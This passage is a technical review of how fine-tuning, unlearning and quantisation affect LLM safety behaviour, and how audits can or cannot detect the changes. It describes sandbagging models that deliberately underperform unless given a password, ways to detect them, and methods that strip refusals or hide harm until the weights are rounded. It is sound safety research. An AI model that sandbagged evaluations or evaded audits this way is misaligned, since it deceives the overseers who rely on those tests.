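Refusal of harmful requests is much less durable. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat gave more harmful answers after fine-tuning on general instructions. In 2024, Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues found the same for Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on school mathematics. People can also remove refusals deliberately, with little training and little loss of other abilities.

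Fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally make a model comply with harmful requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that had complied with almost none of the harmful requests in a standard test. After training on just 100 harmless examples, compliance reached 85.7% in the worst case. Accuracy on school science questions fell by only about 10%. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that compliance in models that take speech as input rose from single-digit percentages to as much as 87% after training on specially selected harmless recordings.

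The cases above are extreme. In *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Llama-2-7B-Chat gave unsafe answers to only 2.4% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples of sorting news by topic. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reported that LoRA training on school mathematics substantially damaged two other models, though less than training on harmful data did. The amount of damage depends heavily on the model and the data, and somewhat on the random seed.

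The answers used in training seem to matter more than the act of training. Fraser and colleagues also replaced the human-written answers in their harmless instruction data with answers from the model they were about to fine-tune. Training on these caused much less harm than training on the originals. This agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' work on forgetting, since training a model to imitate its own answers should change its outputs very little.

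Even when a model stops refusing, it may still recognise the request as harmful. Guo and colleagues decoded the internal activity of a fine-tuned model layer by layer, as if each layer were the last. Support for refusal words still rose in the later layers, but support for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. Experiments that copied activity between the safe and fine-tuned models suggested that the outcome changed mainly in the final layer. Starting the answer with a refusal-style phrase could halve harmful compliance without changing the weights, and a few safety examples restored refusals. Fine-tuning had apparently shifted the balance from refusal to compliance without erasing the knowledge behind either.

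Guo and colleagues attribute the fragility to curvature. They estimated how sensitive the refusal answers were to each part of the network and found that the largest value in one part of the final layer rose by a factor of 11.2 after fine-tuning, compared with 1.2 for science answers. But their estimate squares the slope of the log probability of a refusal, and this slope grows as refusals become less likely. For a choice between two words, the slope with respect to the score of the refusal word is 1 − p, where p is the probability of refusing. If p falls from 99% to 10%, the slope rises from 0.01 to 0.9 and its square grows by a factor of 8,100. Some of the measured sharpening may therefore result from the lost refusals rather than cause them. The copying experiment does not have this problem and is stronger evidence for the role of the final layer.

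### Does safety have a preferred direction?

Yang and colleagues propose that a model stays safe if it moves along its alignment direction, which they get by subtracting the base model's weights from the aligned model's. They compared this with a harmful direction, the change in weights produced by fine-tuning on harmful examples. Llama-2 could move about 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along the harmful one and stay safe. The ratio was about 44 for Qwen-2 and 67 for Gemma-2.

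This fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that safety fails sooner along directions taken from harmful training. But Yang and colleagues describe movement at right angles to the alignment direction as dangerous in general. In a space with billions of dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to any given one, and models tolerate random noise well, so the danger must come from particular perpendicular directions.

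They also measured the cosine of the angle between directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Their harmful directions had an average cosine of 0.00063 with the alignment direction, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. They take the smaller average as evidence that the harmful directions are closer to perpendicular to the alignment direction than chance would produce.

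The cosine between a random direction and a fixed one in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size. It behaves like a single coordinate of a vector of length 1, and the squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so they average 1/d. Llama-2-7B has about 6.7 billion weights, so the typical cosine by chance would be about 0.000012. The harmful cosine is about 50 times as large as this, and the random cosine about 700 times.

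So if the cosines cover all the weights, the harmful direction is further from perpendicular to the alignment direction than an independent random direction would be. The cosine reported for the random direction, 0.0085, is stranger, since it would be typical of a space with only about 14,000 dimensions. Yang and colleagues may have averaged cosines over small parts of the network, but they don't state how many weights each cosine covers. The comparison is therefore poor evidence about the shape of the safe region, though their measurements of tolerated movement don't depend on it.

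### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples can lead to broad bad behaviour, called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found this effect in 2025 with insecure code, but not with matched control datasets. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues found in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* that training a model to stop refusing in one narrow domain can also lead to it.

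Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues studied simpler versions of the effect the same year. Turner's group produced broad misalignment with a rank-1 LoRA update, using data such as bad medical or risky financial advice, and saw a sharp transition during training. In Soligo's analysis, models fine-tuned on different data represented the misalignment along similar directions. If many kinds of narrow data lead to the same internal change, broad misalignment would look like a region that many training runs can reach, not an accident of one weight vector. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) review this work and test parts of it in *An Emergent Mirage*.

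Rao and colleagues tested whether the change lasts under further training. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on pairs of safe and risky answers to the same financial questions, in three phases such as risky, safe and risky again. After every 25 steps, they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each. Another language model graded the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for agreement with human values.

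Misalignment appeared in the first risky phase, as in the earlier work. About 40 safe examples then removed most of it, and in the single-adapter runs a second risky phase did not bring it back. Both effects depended largely on a superficial difference in the data, since the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. Experiments with bad medical advice showed similar trends.

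They also looked for the sharp transition by tracking the direction of the LoRA update. The direction turned suddenly at about step 200 of the first phase, but this did not coincide with the change in behaviour and did not recur in later phases.

These results weaken claims that emergent misalignment is permanent and easy to detect in the weights. Rao and colleagues did reproduce the effect, so the results don't show that it is unreal. Every change to the weights came from further training, so the results also don't show how the effect responds to random noise in the weights.

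Although the model gave harmful answers to harmless questions, Rao and colleagues saw no strong sign of misalignment when they also tried a standard set of harmful requests. A test of refusals alone could therefore miss emergent misalignment, just as a test of science questions would miss most of the damage that Guo and colleagues found.

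## Can a safety property be made to hold across a whole region?

Developers want a safety property, such as refusing dangerous requests, to hold both for the weights they release and for those that later training will reach. Ordinary safety training lowers the loss only at the current weights, so a model can do well on it even if nearby weights fail. Some researchers try to widen the region in which a behaviour holds. Others move a model far from weights that had an unwanted ability, or correct its behaviour during or after fine-tuning.

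### Training on perturbed weights

Noise-averaged training aims to make a model tolerate random changes to its weights. At each step, it adds fresh Gaussian noise to the weights, computes the gradient at the noisy weights, and uses that gradient to update the noise-free weights. Over many steps, this lowers the average loss of noisy copies of the model.

In the chain network with loss (ab − 1)², the average loss under noise of standard deviation σ is

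(ab − 1)² + σ²(a² + b²) + σ⁴.

With σ = 0.1, this is about 0.02 at (1, 1) and about 1.0 at (10, 0.1), although both points give the same function. Noise-averaged training would therefore move the weights along the curve ab = 1 towards (1, 1).

Sharpness-aware training targets the worst nearby point instead. At each step, it moves the weights a fixed distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Each step needs two gradient computations, which roughly doubles the compute.

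Noise-averaged training and sharpness-aware training can favour different solutions. In a quadratic bowl, noise with standard deviation σ raises the average loss by ½σ² times the sum of the curvatures, while the worst move of length ρ raises it by ½ρ² times the largest curvature. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and two solutions. Solution A has a curvature of 100 in one direction and none in the others, while solution B has a curvature of 1 in every direction. Noise with σ = 0.1 raises the average loss by 0.5 at A and by 5 at B, so noise-averaged training favours A. An attacker who can choose the direction of a move of length 0.1 can raise the loss by 0.5 at A but by only 0.005 at B, so sharpness-aware training, which guards against the worst move, favours B.

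Chen and colleagues tested noise-averaged training on a GPT-2-sized language model with 127 million weights. They trained one copy on web text with AdamW and another with noise of σ = 0.01, then fine-tuned both on the Alpaca instructions. Before fine-tuning, the noise-trained copy had a slightly higher loss on web text, 2.97 against 2.94. After fine-tuning, its loss on web text was 3.37, against 3.49 for the other copy. Its loss rose by 0.40 instead of 0.55, which is about a quarter less forgetting.

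They also compared the methods in shorter training runs. The table shows the loss on the original web text after adding Gaussian noise and after fine-tuning on C4, another collection of web text. The distances are calculated assuming 127 million weights.

| Training method | Unchanged weights | Noise, distance 394 | Fine-tuning, distance 1.7 | Fine-tuning, distance 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 7.41 | 6.26 | 8.53 |
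| Sharpness-aware (ρ = 1) | 3.08 | 5.01 | 3.59 | 8.26 |
| Noise-averaged (σ = 0.01) | 3.11 | 3.52 | 3.84 | 6.69 |

Both methods reduced forgetting. Sharpness-aware training gave the lowest loss after the shorter move of the weights, and noise-averaged training did so after the longer one. Fine-tuning on mathematics and code gave the same pattern.

Chen and colleagues argue that the damage from random noise is an upper bound on the damage from harmless fine-tuning. Their numbers contradict this if we compare equal distances. In every row of their table, the longer fine-tuning run did more damage than noise that moved the model a hundred times as far. Tolerance of noise may still help predict which of two models will forget less. But the experiment did not measure refusals, and its models were about a sixtieth the size of the seven-billion-weight chat models whose safety basins researchers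 have mapped.

### Aiming the perturbation at harmful training

A developer who wants refusals to survive can perturb the weights in the direction that harmful fine-tuning would take. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals* (2026) does this with a simulated attack. At each training step, the method computes the gradient g_h of the loss on harmful answers, takes one step of fixed length that lowers this loss, and computes the gradient g̃_h at the new weights. It then updates the original weights with

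g_s + λ(g_h − g̃_h),

where g_s is the gradient from ordinary safety training and λ sets the strength of the defence.

The second term reduces the simulated attack's progress. If the step would lower the loss on harmful answers from 5 to 3, the term penalizes that drop of 2. For a short step, the drop is roughly the length of the step times the slope of the harmful loss, so the method flattens the harmful loss around the stored weights. A real attacker can take many steps and end up well outside the area that one simulated step covers.

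### A proof about nearby weights

Chen and colleagues also adapt a technique called randomised smoothing to prove a limit on how much fine-tuning can damage a model. Suppose a benchmark gives every weight vector a score between 0 and 1. Let p be the average score of noisy copies of a model, with noise of standard deviation σ. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a distance r, in any direction, the average score of noisy copies of the new model is at least

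Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

The formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of failures. Suppose every noisy copy either passes or fails. Moving the model by r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r. The move does the most damage when a flat boundary at right angles to it separates the copies that pass from those that fail. If a share p of the copies pass, the centre of the cloud is σΦ⁻¹(p) from this boundary, and the move brings it closer by r. Noise parallel to the boundary makes no difference, because it never carries a copy across.

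Chen and colleagues estimate that p is at least 0.9 for Qwen2.5-7B on the refusal benchmark AdvBench with σ = 0.003. The guaranteed score is then 83% at r = 0.001 and falls to 50% at r of about 0.0038 (Φ⁻¹(0.9) × σ ≈ 1.28 × 0.003). It is only 2% at r = 0.01, the distance they list as the guaranteed region.

Real fine-tuning moves the weights much further. The shortest measured run, on harmful examples with a very low learning rate, moved them by 0.071, about 18 times the distance at which the guarantee falls to one half. The two Alpaca runs moved them by 0.25 and 3.14. A better score would hardly help, since even with p = 0.999999 the guarantee would fall to one half at a distance of only about 0.014.

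A typical noisy copy lies about 260 from the original, but the noise moves the weights only about 0.003 along any one direction. The proof must cover moves in the worst direction, and the noisy copies provide little evidence about longer moves in that direction, so the guaranteed distance is tiny. That distance is a lower bound, so a model outside the guaranteed region may still refuse everything it should.

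The proof also covers only the average over noisy copies, not the stored model. In principle, the stored weights could fail every test while 90% of their noisy copies passed. A developer could use the guarantee directly by adding fresh noise to the weights before answering each request, though this would make the model somewhat less accurate. Chen and colleagues suggest that one noisy copy would usually be enough, and they give a theorem that limits how far its score can fall below the average. But the theorem assumes that a small change in the weights can change the score only slightly. A benchmark that marks each answer right or wrong breaks this assumption, because its score jumps whenever a mark changes.

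### Keeping removed knowledge away

A developer who uses unlearning wants the removed knowledge to stay absent through later training. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied this in *From Dormant to Deleted*, using image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch without the unwanted examples. They used the retrained model as a standard for comparison.

They chose a forget set of unusual pictures, such as atypical aeroplanes, because a model can recognise typical ones without training on them. The retrained model classified about 50% of the unusual aeroplanes correctly, and several unlearning methods also brought accuracy down to about 50%. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the retain set alone. The retrained model stayed at about 50%, but some of the unlearned models rose to nearly 100%, so they still had the knowledge they had stopped showing.

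Siddiqui and colleagues looked for properties of the weights that would predict this recovery. Models that had moved further from their original weights generally recovered less, as did models with a barrier on the straight line back to the original. The retrained model and the more resistant unlearned models had such a barrier, while a vulnerable model such as the one from SCRUB had none.

They then tried to produce these properties deliberately:

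- One method added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.02 to every weight and then repaired the model by fine-tuning on the retain set.
- Another rewarded distance from the original weights during training.
- A third used the barrier-building method of Lubana and colleagues.

The noise method and the distance method resisted relearning best. The barrier method created the largest barrier but moved the weights less and gave weaker protection, so distance predicted resistance more reliably than barrier size did. The most resistant models also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images.

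Distance from the original weights could matter more here than a wide basin. The original weights still contain the unwanted knowledge, so moving an unlearned model all the way back to them restores that knowledge. The distance to the original is therefore an upper limit on how far the model can move in its worst-case direction and stay unlearned. If the original is only 1 unit away, the limit is still 1 unit even if the model tolerates random noise at a distance of 100. A wide region of low loss on the retain set can even be a problem if it contains the original model, because later fine-tuning could drift back without meeting a barrier.

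Distance is at best necessary, however, because weights can move far without removing the knowledge. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, tested the idea on Llama models with one and three billion weights. They measured how much forgotten text could be recovered from each unlearned model after further training on a mixture of forgotten and retained examples. Across 30 models that still worked properly, greater distance went with less recovery, but only weakly (rank correlation −0.36). Among the larger models, the unlearning method selective pruning moved the weights by 192, while another method, NPO, moved them by 1.5. Yet about twice as much knowledge returned after selective pruning as after NPO, averaged over three kinds of further training.

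A measure of which weights had moved did much better, with a correlation of −0.78. The measure is high when unlearning mainly changes weights that are important for the forgotten material but not for the retained material. In a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights, the gradient for a weight scales with the size of that weight's input. If the input is active only on forgotten material, fine-tuning on retained material will hardly change the weight, so this fine-tuning cannot easily undo the edit. Training on the forgotten material makes the input active again, which weakens the protection.

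Linear connectivity between two unlearned models also may not mean that their unlearning is equally hard to reverse. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, unlearned one model with a full forget set and another with as little as 5% of it. The two models scored about equally well on forgetting and were linearly connected, but the unlearning done with the smaller set appeared easier to reverse.

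*SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 works on preventing or removing memorisation, therefore recommends checking whether a model has forgotten something at nearby weights as well as at the stored ones. In the paper's own test on image classifiers, limited changes to the weights brought back more knowledge after most unlearning methods than after retraining from scratch.

### Holding or restoring refusals

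A company that runs the fine-tuning itself can intervene while the weights are changing. Yang and colleagues did this with their alignment direction, which runs from the base weights to the aligned weights. They split each update into a part along that direction and a part perpendicular to it, then added the squared length of the perpendicular part, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the loss. If the alignment direction is (1, 0) and the update is (0.3, 0.4), the perpendicular part is (0, 0.4) and the penalty is 0.16 times the chosen strength.

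The experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned on sets of 1,000 examples, of which between none and 20% were harmful. On average, the model gave unsafe answers to 21.5% of new harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 4.1% after fine-tuning with the penalty. Accuracy on the intended task was almost the same, at 83.3% without the penalty and 83.8% with it. The reason for the improvement is less certain. Almost all of a typical update is at right angles to the alignment direction, so the penalty may work largely by limiting how far the weights move.

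Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, repair a model after fine-tuning. Their method raises the loss on harmful answers while trying to keep the loss on useful ones nearly unchanged. The basic update is

H⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on useful ones. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shortens the update in directions where useful behaviour is sensitive. If H has curvatures of 100 and 1 and g is (1, 1), the update is (0.01, 1), almost entirely in the less sensitive direction. For the same increase in harmful loss, this raises the useful loss about 25 times less than moving along (1, 1) would.

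Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three models on general instructions and then repaired them, reducing harmful responses to 0% for Llama 2, 1.5% for Qwen2.5 and 3.0% for Llama 3.1, with comparable performance on the fine-tuning task. They also report that the repaired models are more robust to weight changes.

They attribute this success to safety structure that survives fine-tuning, because losses on harmful examples before and after fine-tuning were highly correlated, at 0.77 or more in six models. But changing every loss by the same amount doesn't affect the correlation. If three harmful answers had losses of 8, 9 and 10 before fine-tuning and 1, 2 and 3 afterwards, the correlation would be 1, even though the model had become far more likely to give each answer. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence for their explanation than the measured drop in harmful responses is for the method's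 effectiveness.

Both methods work only if whoever fine-tunes the model uses them. Someone who downloads the weights can skip the penalty or the repair, so models with public weights need defences that developers build in before release.

### Independent tests

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models with public weights, including five with built-in defences against tampering. For each combination of model and attack, they searched for the settings that made the model most harmful while preserving most of its general ability. Every model, including the five with defences, lost its safeguards under at least one attack.

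This search probably explains why defences do worse in independent tests than in their designers' own. A defence can work against one learning rate or dataset and fail against another. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which Stephen Casper and colleagues observed that designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. In tests by other groups, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps.

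### Proofs that do not depend on distance

Some unlearning methods come with a guarantee that covers later training of any length. Certified unlearning compares two random procedures, unlearning a model and retraining it without the unwanted data. For every set S of weight vectors, the chance that unlearning ends in S must be at most

e^ε × (the chance that retraining ends in S) + ζ,

and the same must hold with the two procedures exchanged. Here ε and ζ are small numbers that set the strength of the guarantee. One way to achieve it is to fine-tune on the retain set with carefully chosen noise.

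S can be any set, including the set of all weight vectors from which a particular attack would recover the knowledge. If ε = 0.1, ζ = 0.001 and the attack would succeed on 5% of retrained models, it would succeed on at most about 5.6% of unlearned models, however far it moved the weights. Zhang, Xia and colleagues also bound how much knowledge a limited change to the weights can recover, and extend this bound to models produced by certified unlearning.

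These guarantees apply to the random procedure, not to a particular file. They also establish only that an unlearned model is about as resistant as a retrained one, and the retrained model may not be very resistant. For example, a model with a single weight θ = 0 contains no information about an unknown number y, but with loss ½(θ − y)², one gradient step of size 1 moves θ to y.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove a general version of this point. Symmetries can change how quickly a model learns without changing its outputs or information content. A certificate based only on information content must hold for every symmetric copy, so it can guarantee no more resistance than the fastest-learning copy has. In their experiments on released language models, rescaling the weights without changing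 the outputs altered how quickly fine-tuning recovered a capability.

Researchers have therefore proved guarantees only for noise-averaged scores within a very small distance, and for unlearning that matches retraining. They have measured, but not proved, the reductions in forgetting, relearning and harmful answers, and those results hold for the models and kinds of training they tried. None of the proofs guarantees that a stored language model will keep refusing dangerous requests after a fine-tuning run of ordinary length.

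## What does an audit of one set of weights show about nearby ones?

Without a proof that covers ordinary updates, most of the evidence that a model is safe comes from audits, in which testers run the model on chosen inputs and check what it does. People often use different weights from the ones tested. Many run a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, and developers keep updating models after an audit. Even with the same weights, different hardware and software carry out the same calculation slightly differently.

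A common form of quantisation uses 4 bits, so each weight in a small group must take one of sixteen values. If the weights in a group run from −0.075 to 0.075, the allowed values are 0.01 apart. Rounding moves each weight by at most 0.005 and typically by about 0.003, much like Gaussian noise with σ = 0.003.

Hardware and software matter because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the sum. A computer that kept three digits would work out (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model adds up billions of products. The order can depend on the program running the model and how many requests it handles at once.

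### Answers that change while the average holds

Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured these effects on two models that choose one option from a fixed list, such as which of 77 purposes a bank customer's message has. A 4-bit copy of the larger model, which has 27 billion weights, changed 1,000 of 31,275 answers. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right and 134 from one wrong answer to another, so the number of correct answers fell by only six. The copy also ran on different software from the original, but the software difference alone changed only 156 answers.

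To separate the causes, they gave 2,400 questions to each version of both models. The table shows how many answers changed.

| What changed | 9 billion weights | 27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting the server (llama.cpp software) | 0 | 0 |
| Restarting the server (vLLM software) | 0 to 20 | 0 to 22 |
| Switching software, same weights | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Handling eight requests at a time instead of one | 8 | 15 |
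| Using a different routine for some layers | 10 | 14 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 21 to 51 | 25 to 39 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 139 | 84 to 136 |

Rounding to 4 bits clearly had the largest effect. Most of the changes were on questions where the original model was unsure. In the full test of the larger model, the original gave its preferred answer a probability below 70% on 17.7% of questions, and 89% of the answers that the 4-bit copy changed were on those questions. Audits often use difficult or adversarial inputs, so auditors may see more changes than ordinary users do. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studied reward models, which score other models' answers, and found that rounding changed 1% to 3% of decisions in cases where accuracy showed no statistically significant change. For small models, the share reached 12% to 13% on adversarial comparisons.

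Merging a LoRA update into the original weights can change some of a model's answers, even though the merged and separate versions would compute the same function in exact arithmetic. *Chinese Decision* (2026) reports that merging in a 16-bit format changed 0.45% to 0.68% of its models' preferred answers. Rounding the merged models to 8 bits changed about 1%.

### Refusals after rounding

Safety behaviour can change much more than these figures suggest. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 versions of six language models. In nine quantised copies, answer quality stayed about the same or improved, but refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine were made with AWQ or GPTQ, which use sample data to decide how to round the weights. A third method, Q4_K_M, also produces roughly 4-bit copies, but refusals changed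 by no more than three points in any of them.

An average over several models can hide large changes in individual ones. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), the average share of harmless requests that models wrongly refused went from 18.6% to 19.1% after rounding to 4 bits. But the share rose by 22.4 points in one small Qwen model and fell by 15.2 points in another.

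If rounding acted like random noise, an auditor could estimate its effect by testing noisy copies. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested this on three chat models with three to four billion weights. Two of them changed, in opposite directions:

- Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 adversarial prompts at full precision and 34.8% after rounding. It stopped complying with 54 prompts and started complying with 13. If changes in both directions were equally likely, so uneven a split would occur less than once in two million tries.
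- Qwen2.5-3B became less safe when Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer. It continued into harmful content for 18.0% of requests at full precision and 24.2% after rounding.

Kaya then made copies with errors of the same total size, by shuffling the real rounding errors or using Gaussian noise. Some of these copies shifted by several points, but the average shift was close to zero. Reversing the sign of every real error reversed the change in behaviour, and scaling the errors scaled the change roughly in proportion. Kaya used only six random controls, but luck would not easily explain that proportional response. The rounding errors in a 4-bit copy therefore move the weights in a particular direction, and random neighbours at the same distance do not represent that copy.

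Kaya also notes that someone can deliberately build a model whose harmful behaviour appears only after rounding.

### What each view asks of an auditor

On the point view, an auditor should test exactly what people will use, and test it again after every change, whether or not the law requires it. This covers more than the weights. Operators can also round the KV cache, where a language model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens while it writes. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), researchers rounded Mistral-7B's cache to 4 bits without changing its weights. Refusals on 320 harmful requests fell only from 114 (35.6%) to 107 (33.4%), but the model now complied with about 23 requests it had refused before and refused about 16 it had previously answered.

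Taken literally, the point view would require a new audit every time someone restarts a server, since restarts changed up to 0.9% of answers in Blagojevich and Sunderland's test. That would be unworkable, so an auditor has to decide which changes are too small to matter, and that decision is a claim about a region.

On the region view, the auditor should test a sample of neighbours and state how far the result applies. A suitable claim might be that, with a given system prompt, at least 90% of copies with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.003 added to the weights refuse every request on a given list. This claim would not cover a 4-bit copy, even one at the same distance from the original.

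### Forty-four copies

Surprisingly few copies are enough to support such a claim. Suppose that exactly 90% of random directions pass the test. The chance that 44 independently chosen copies all pass is then

0.9^44 ≈ 0.0097,

which is just under 1%. If fewer than 90% of directions pass, the chance is smaller still. So after 44 passes in a row, an auditor can state with 99% confidence that at least 90% of random directions pass. Forty-three passes would not quite be enough, because 0.9^43 is about 0.0108.

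Stronger claims require more copies. To establish that at least 99% of directions pass, an auditor needs 459 passes in a row, and for 99.9%, 4,603. If one copy fails, the auditor can still support the 90% claim, but needs 64 copies instead of 44.

Chen and colleagues used this kind of reasoning for their claim that more than 90% of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's refusal score unchanged. They computed an interval with both a lower and an upper limit and split the 1% chance of error between them, so 51 copies would have to pass to support the claim. They set their sample size at 100,000. When they doubled the noise, they could claim only that more than 65% of directions passed.

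This calculation does not depend on the number of weights, so forty-four passes support the same claim for a network with two weights as for one with a trillion. This keeps the number of samples low, but it also means that they can miss almost every direction that matters.

### Why the sample misses training

Fine-tuning moves the weights in a direction that depends on the data, and random directions almost never resemble it. In d dimensions, at most a fraction e^(−dc²/2) of random directions have a cosine of at least c with a given direction. For Qwen2.5-7B, that fraction is below 1 in 10^165,000 even for a cosine of 0.01, which is an angle of more than 89 degrees. More than 99.9% of random directions could therefore pass the test even if every direction that fine-tuning could plausibly take failed it.

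Suppose a model of this size stops refusing harmful requests once its weights move more than 0.05 in one particular direction. With noise of σ = 0.003, the chance that a copy moves that far in that direction is about 1 in 10^62, so an auditor who tested a billion copies would see no failures. But Chen and colleagues' shortest run on harmful examples, which moved the weights by 0.071, would end refusals if it went in that direction. Random copies are better evidence about accidental changes unrelated to the behaviour, such as small differences in arithmetic.

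### Do findings about a model's insides carry over?

Some audits also examine a model's internal activity. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a property from this activity, such as whether the model is treating a request as harmful. Training a probe takes labelled examples, so it would save work if a probe built for one version of the model also worked on the next.

There is some reason to expect an audit's findings to carry over within a lineage, the chain of training steps by which one model descends from another. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, and a short run probably leaves most of the internal layout in place. Two separately trained models can differ by a rotation of the residual stream. Such a rotation can leave a transformer's outputs unchanged but would make an old probe useless, because the probe would read the wrong combinations of activations.

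Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, found that probing a parent model can predict how its fine-tuned descendant will behave. In one test, they assigned each continent an arbitrary animal, such as a crab for Europe, and fine-tuned a model to link some places to their continent's animal without telling it the rule. They then checked whether it gave the right animal for other places. Before fine-tuning, they had measured how accurately a probe could read a place's continent from the parent's activity.

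Across 70 such relations, the probe's accuracy in the parent correlated with how well the fine-tuned model handled new cases, at between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of 11 models. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the parent recalled the original facts, how often the subjects appeared in pretraining text and the size of each relation. This is good evidence that the parent's internal structure affects what its descendants learn, but it doesn't establish that a probe fitted to the parent will still give correct readings in a descendant.

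*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) includes a more direct test, on models trained to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, in some evaluations unless the prompt contains a password. The researchers took features that a sparse autoencoder had learned from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and looked for them in two fine-tuned descendants, Cedar and Oak. One feature seemed relevant because its automatically generated description was about the assistant admitting that its information might be wrong.

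In Cedar, this feature was more active during the tests than during ordinary conversation, and the increase was larger than in the parent or in Cedar with the password. But fine-tuning had also lowered the feature's activity during ordinary conversation. The difference between the models appeared only after the researchers corrected for this shift, so an auditor who kept the parent's threshold for a suspicious reading could have missed it. The feature's strength was also only weakly related to the amount of sandbagging.

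A finding can also carry over almost perfectly without helping to predict behaviour. Earlier research found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in their internal activity. Kadadekar compared this direction before and after quantisation and found a cosine above 0.97 between the two in every copy examined. The copies that had lost many of their refusals scored no differently from the others. Kaya found that rounding shifted the activity of both affected models along their refusal directions, but it did the same in copies whose behaviour had not changed. An auditor who finds the refusal direction intact in a new version still needs to test the refusals.

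### Using noise to uncover hidden abilities

Auditors can also add noise to the weights to find out whether a model is hiding an ability. In 2024, Cameron Tice and colleagues reported that noise could improve the scores of models that researchers had prompted or trained to sandbag, while ordinary models tended to get worse. A plausible explanation is that noise can disrupt whatever makes the model underperform before it damages the ability.

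*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tried a version of this on Cedar and Oak, with noise that changed each weight matrix in only a few directions. The paper measured the improvement ratio, which is a model's best accuracy at any noise level divided by its accuracy without noise. If a model scores 40% without noise and 50% at its best noise level, the ratio is 1.25.

The ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant, but the two groups overlapped too much to identify a sandbagging model reliably. For models that were only prompted to underperform, the ratio was typically about 2.

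Taking the best of several scores also produces some improvement by luck. Suppose an honest model scores 50% without noise, and its scores at ten noise levels vary independently around 50% with a standard deviation of five points. The best of the ten will average about 58%, a ratio of about 1.15. An auditor therefore needs to know the usual ratio for honest models on the same task and retest the best noisy copy on new questions.

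Adding the noise to a model's internal activity instead of its weights has also produced mixed results. *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* calls noise "surprisingly ineffective" in one attempt to recover a hidden ability.

More targeted changes seem to work better. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads whose connections with related heads weakened most when a model was sandbagging. In all four models they tested, switching off these heads recovered more of the hidden performance, on average, than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads. Accuracy under honest instructions fell by at most 1.25 points. But they chose the heads by comparing honest and sandbagging answers from the same model, and an auditor may not have both.

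Fine-tuning was the most effective method in the auditing game. Training on a single correct solution to a task fully restored the hidden performance on that task. It overshot for Oak, raising its score on a set of computer security problems by 35 points, compared with 13 for the password. Some honest models also gained about 10 points on other tasks, so a large improvement does not prove that a model was sandbagging. Still, changing the weights in one direction chosen by training revealed more than changing them in many random directions.

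### Extending a result to an updated model

To judge whether an audit result still holds after an update, an auditor needs a record of the data and method behind the update, as well as its size. Qwen's official long-context version lies at a distance of about 152 from the model that Chen and colleagues started with, roughly 2,000 times as far as their run on harmful examples, but the harmful direction was still the more dangerous one.

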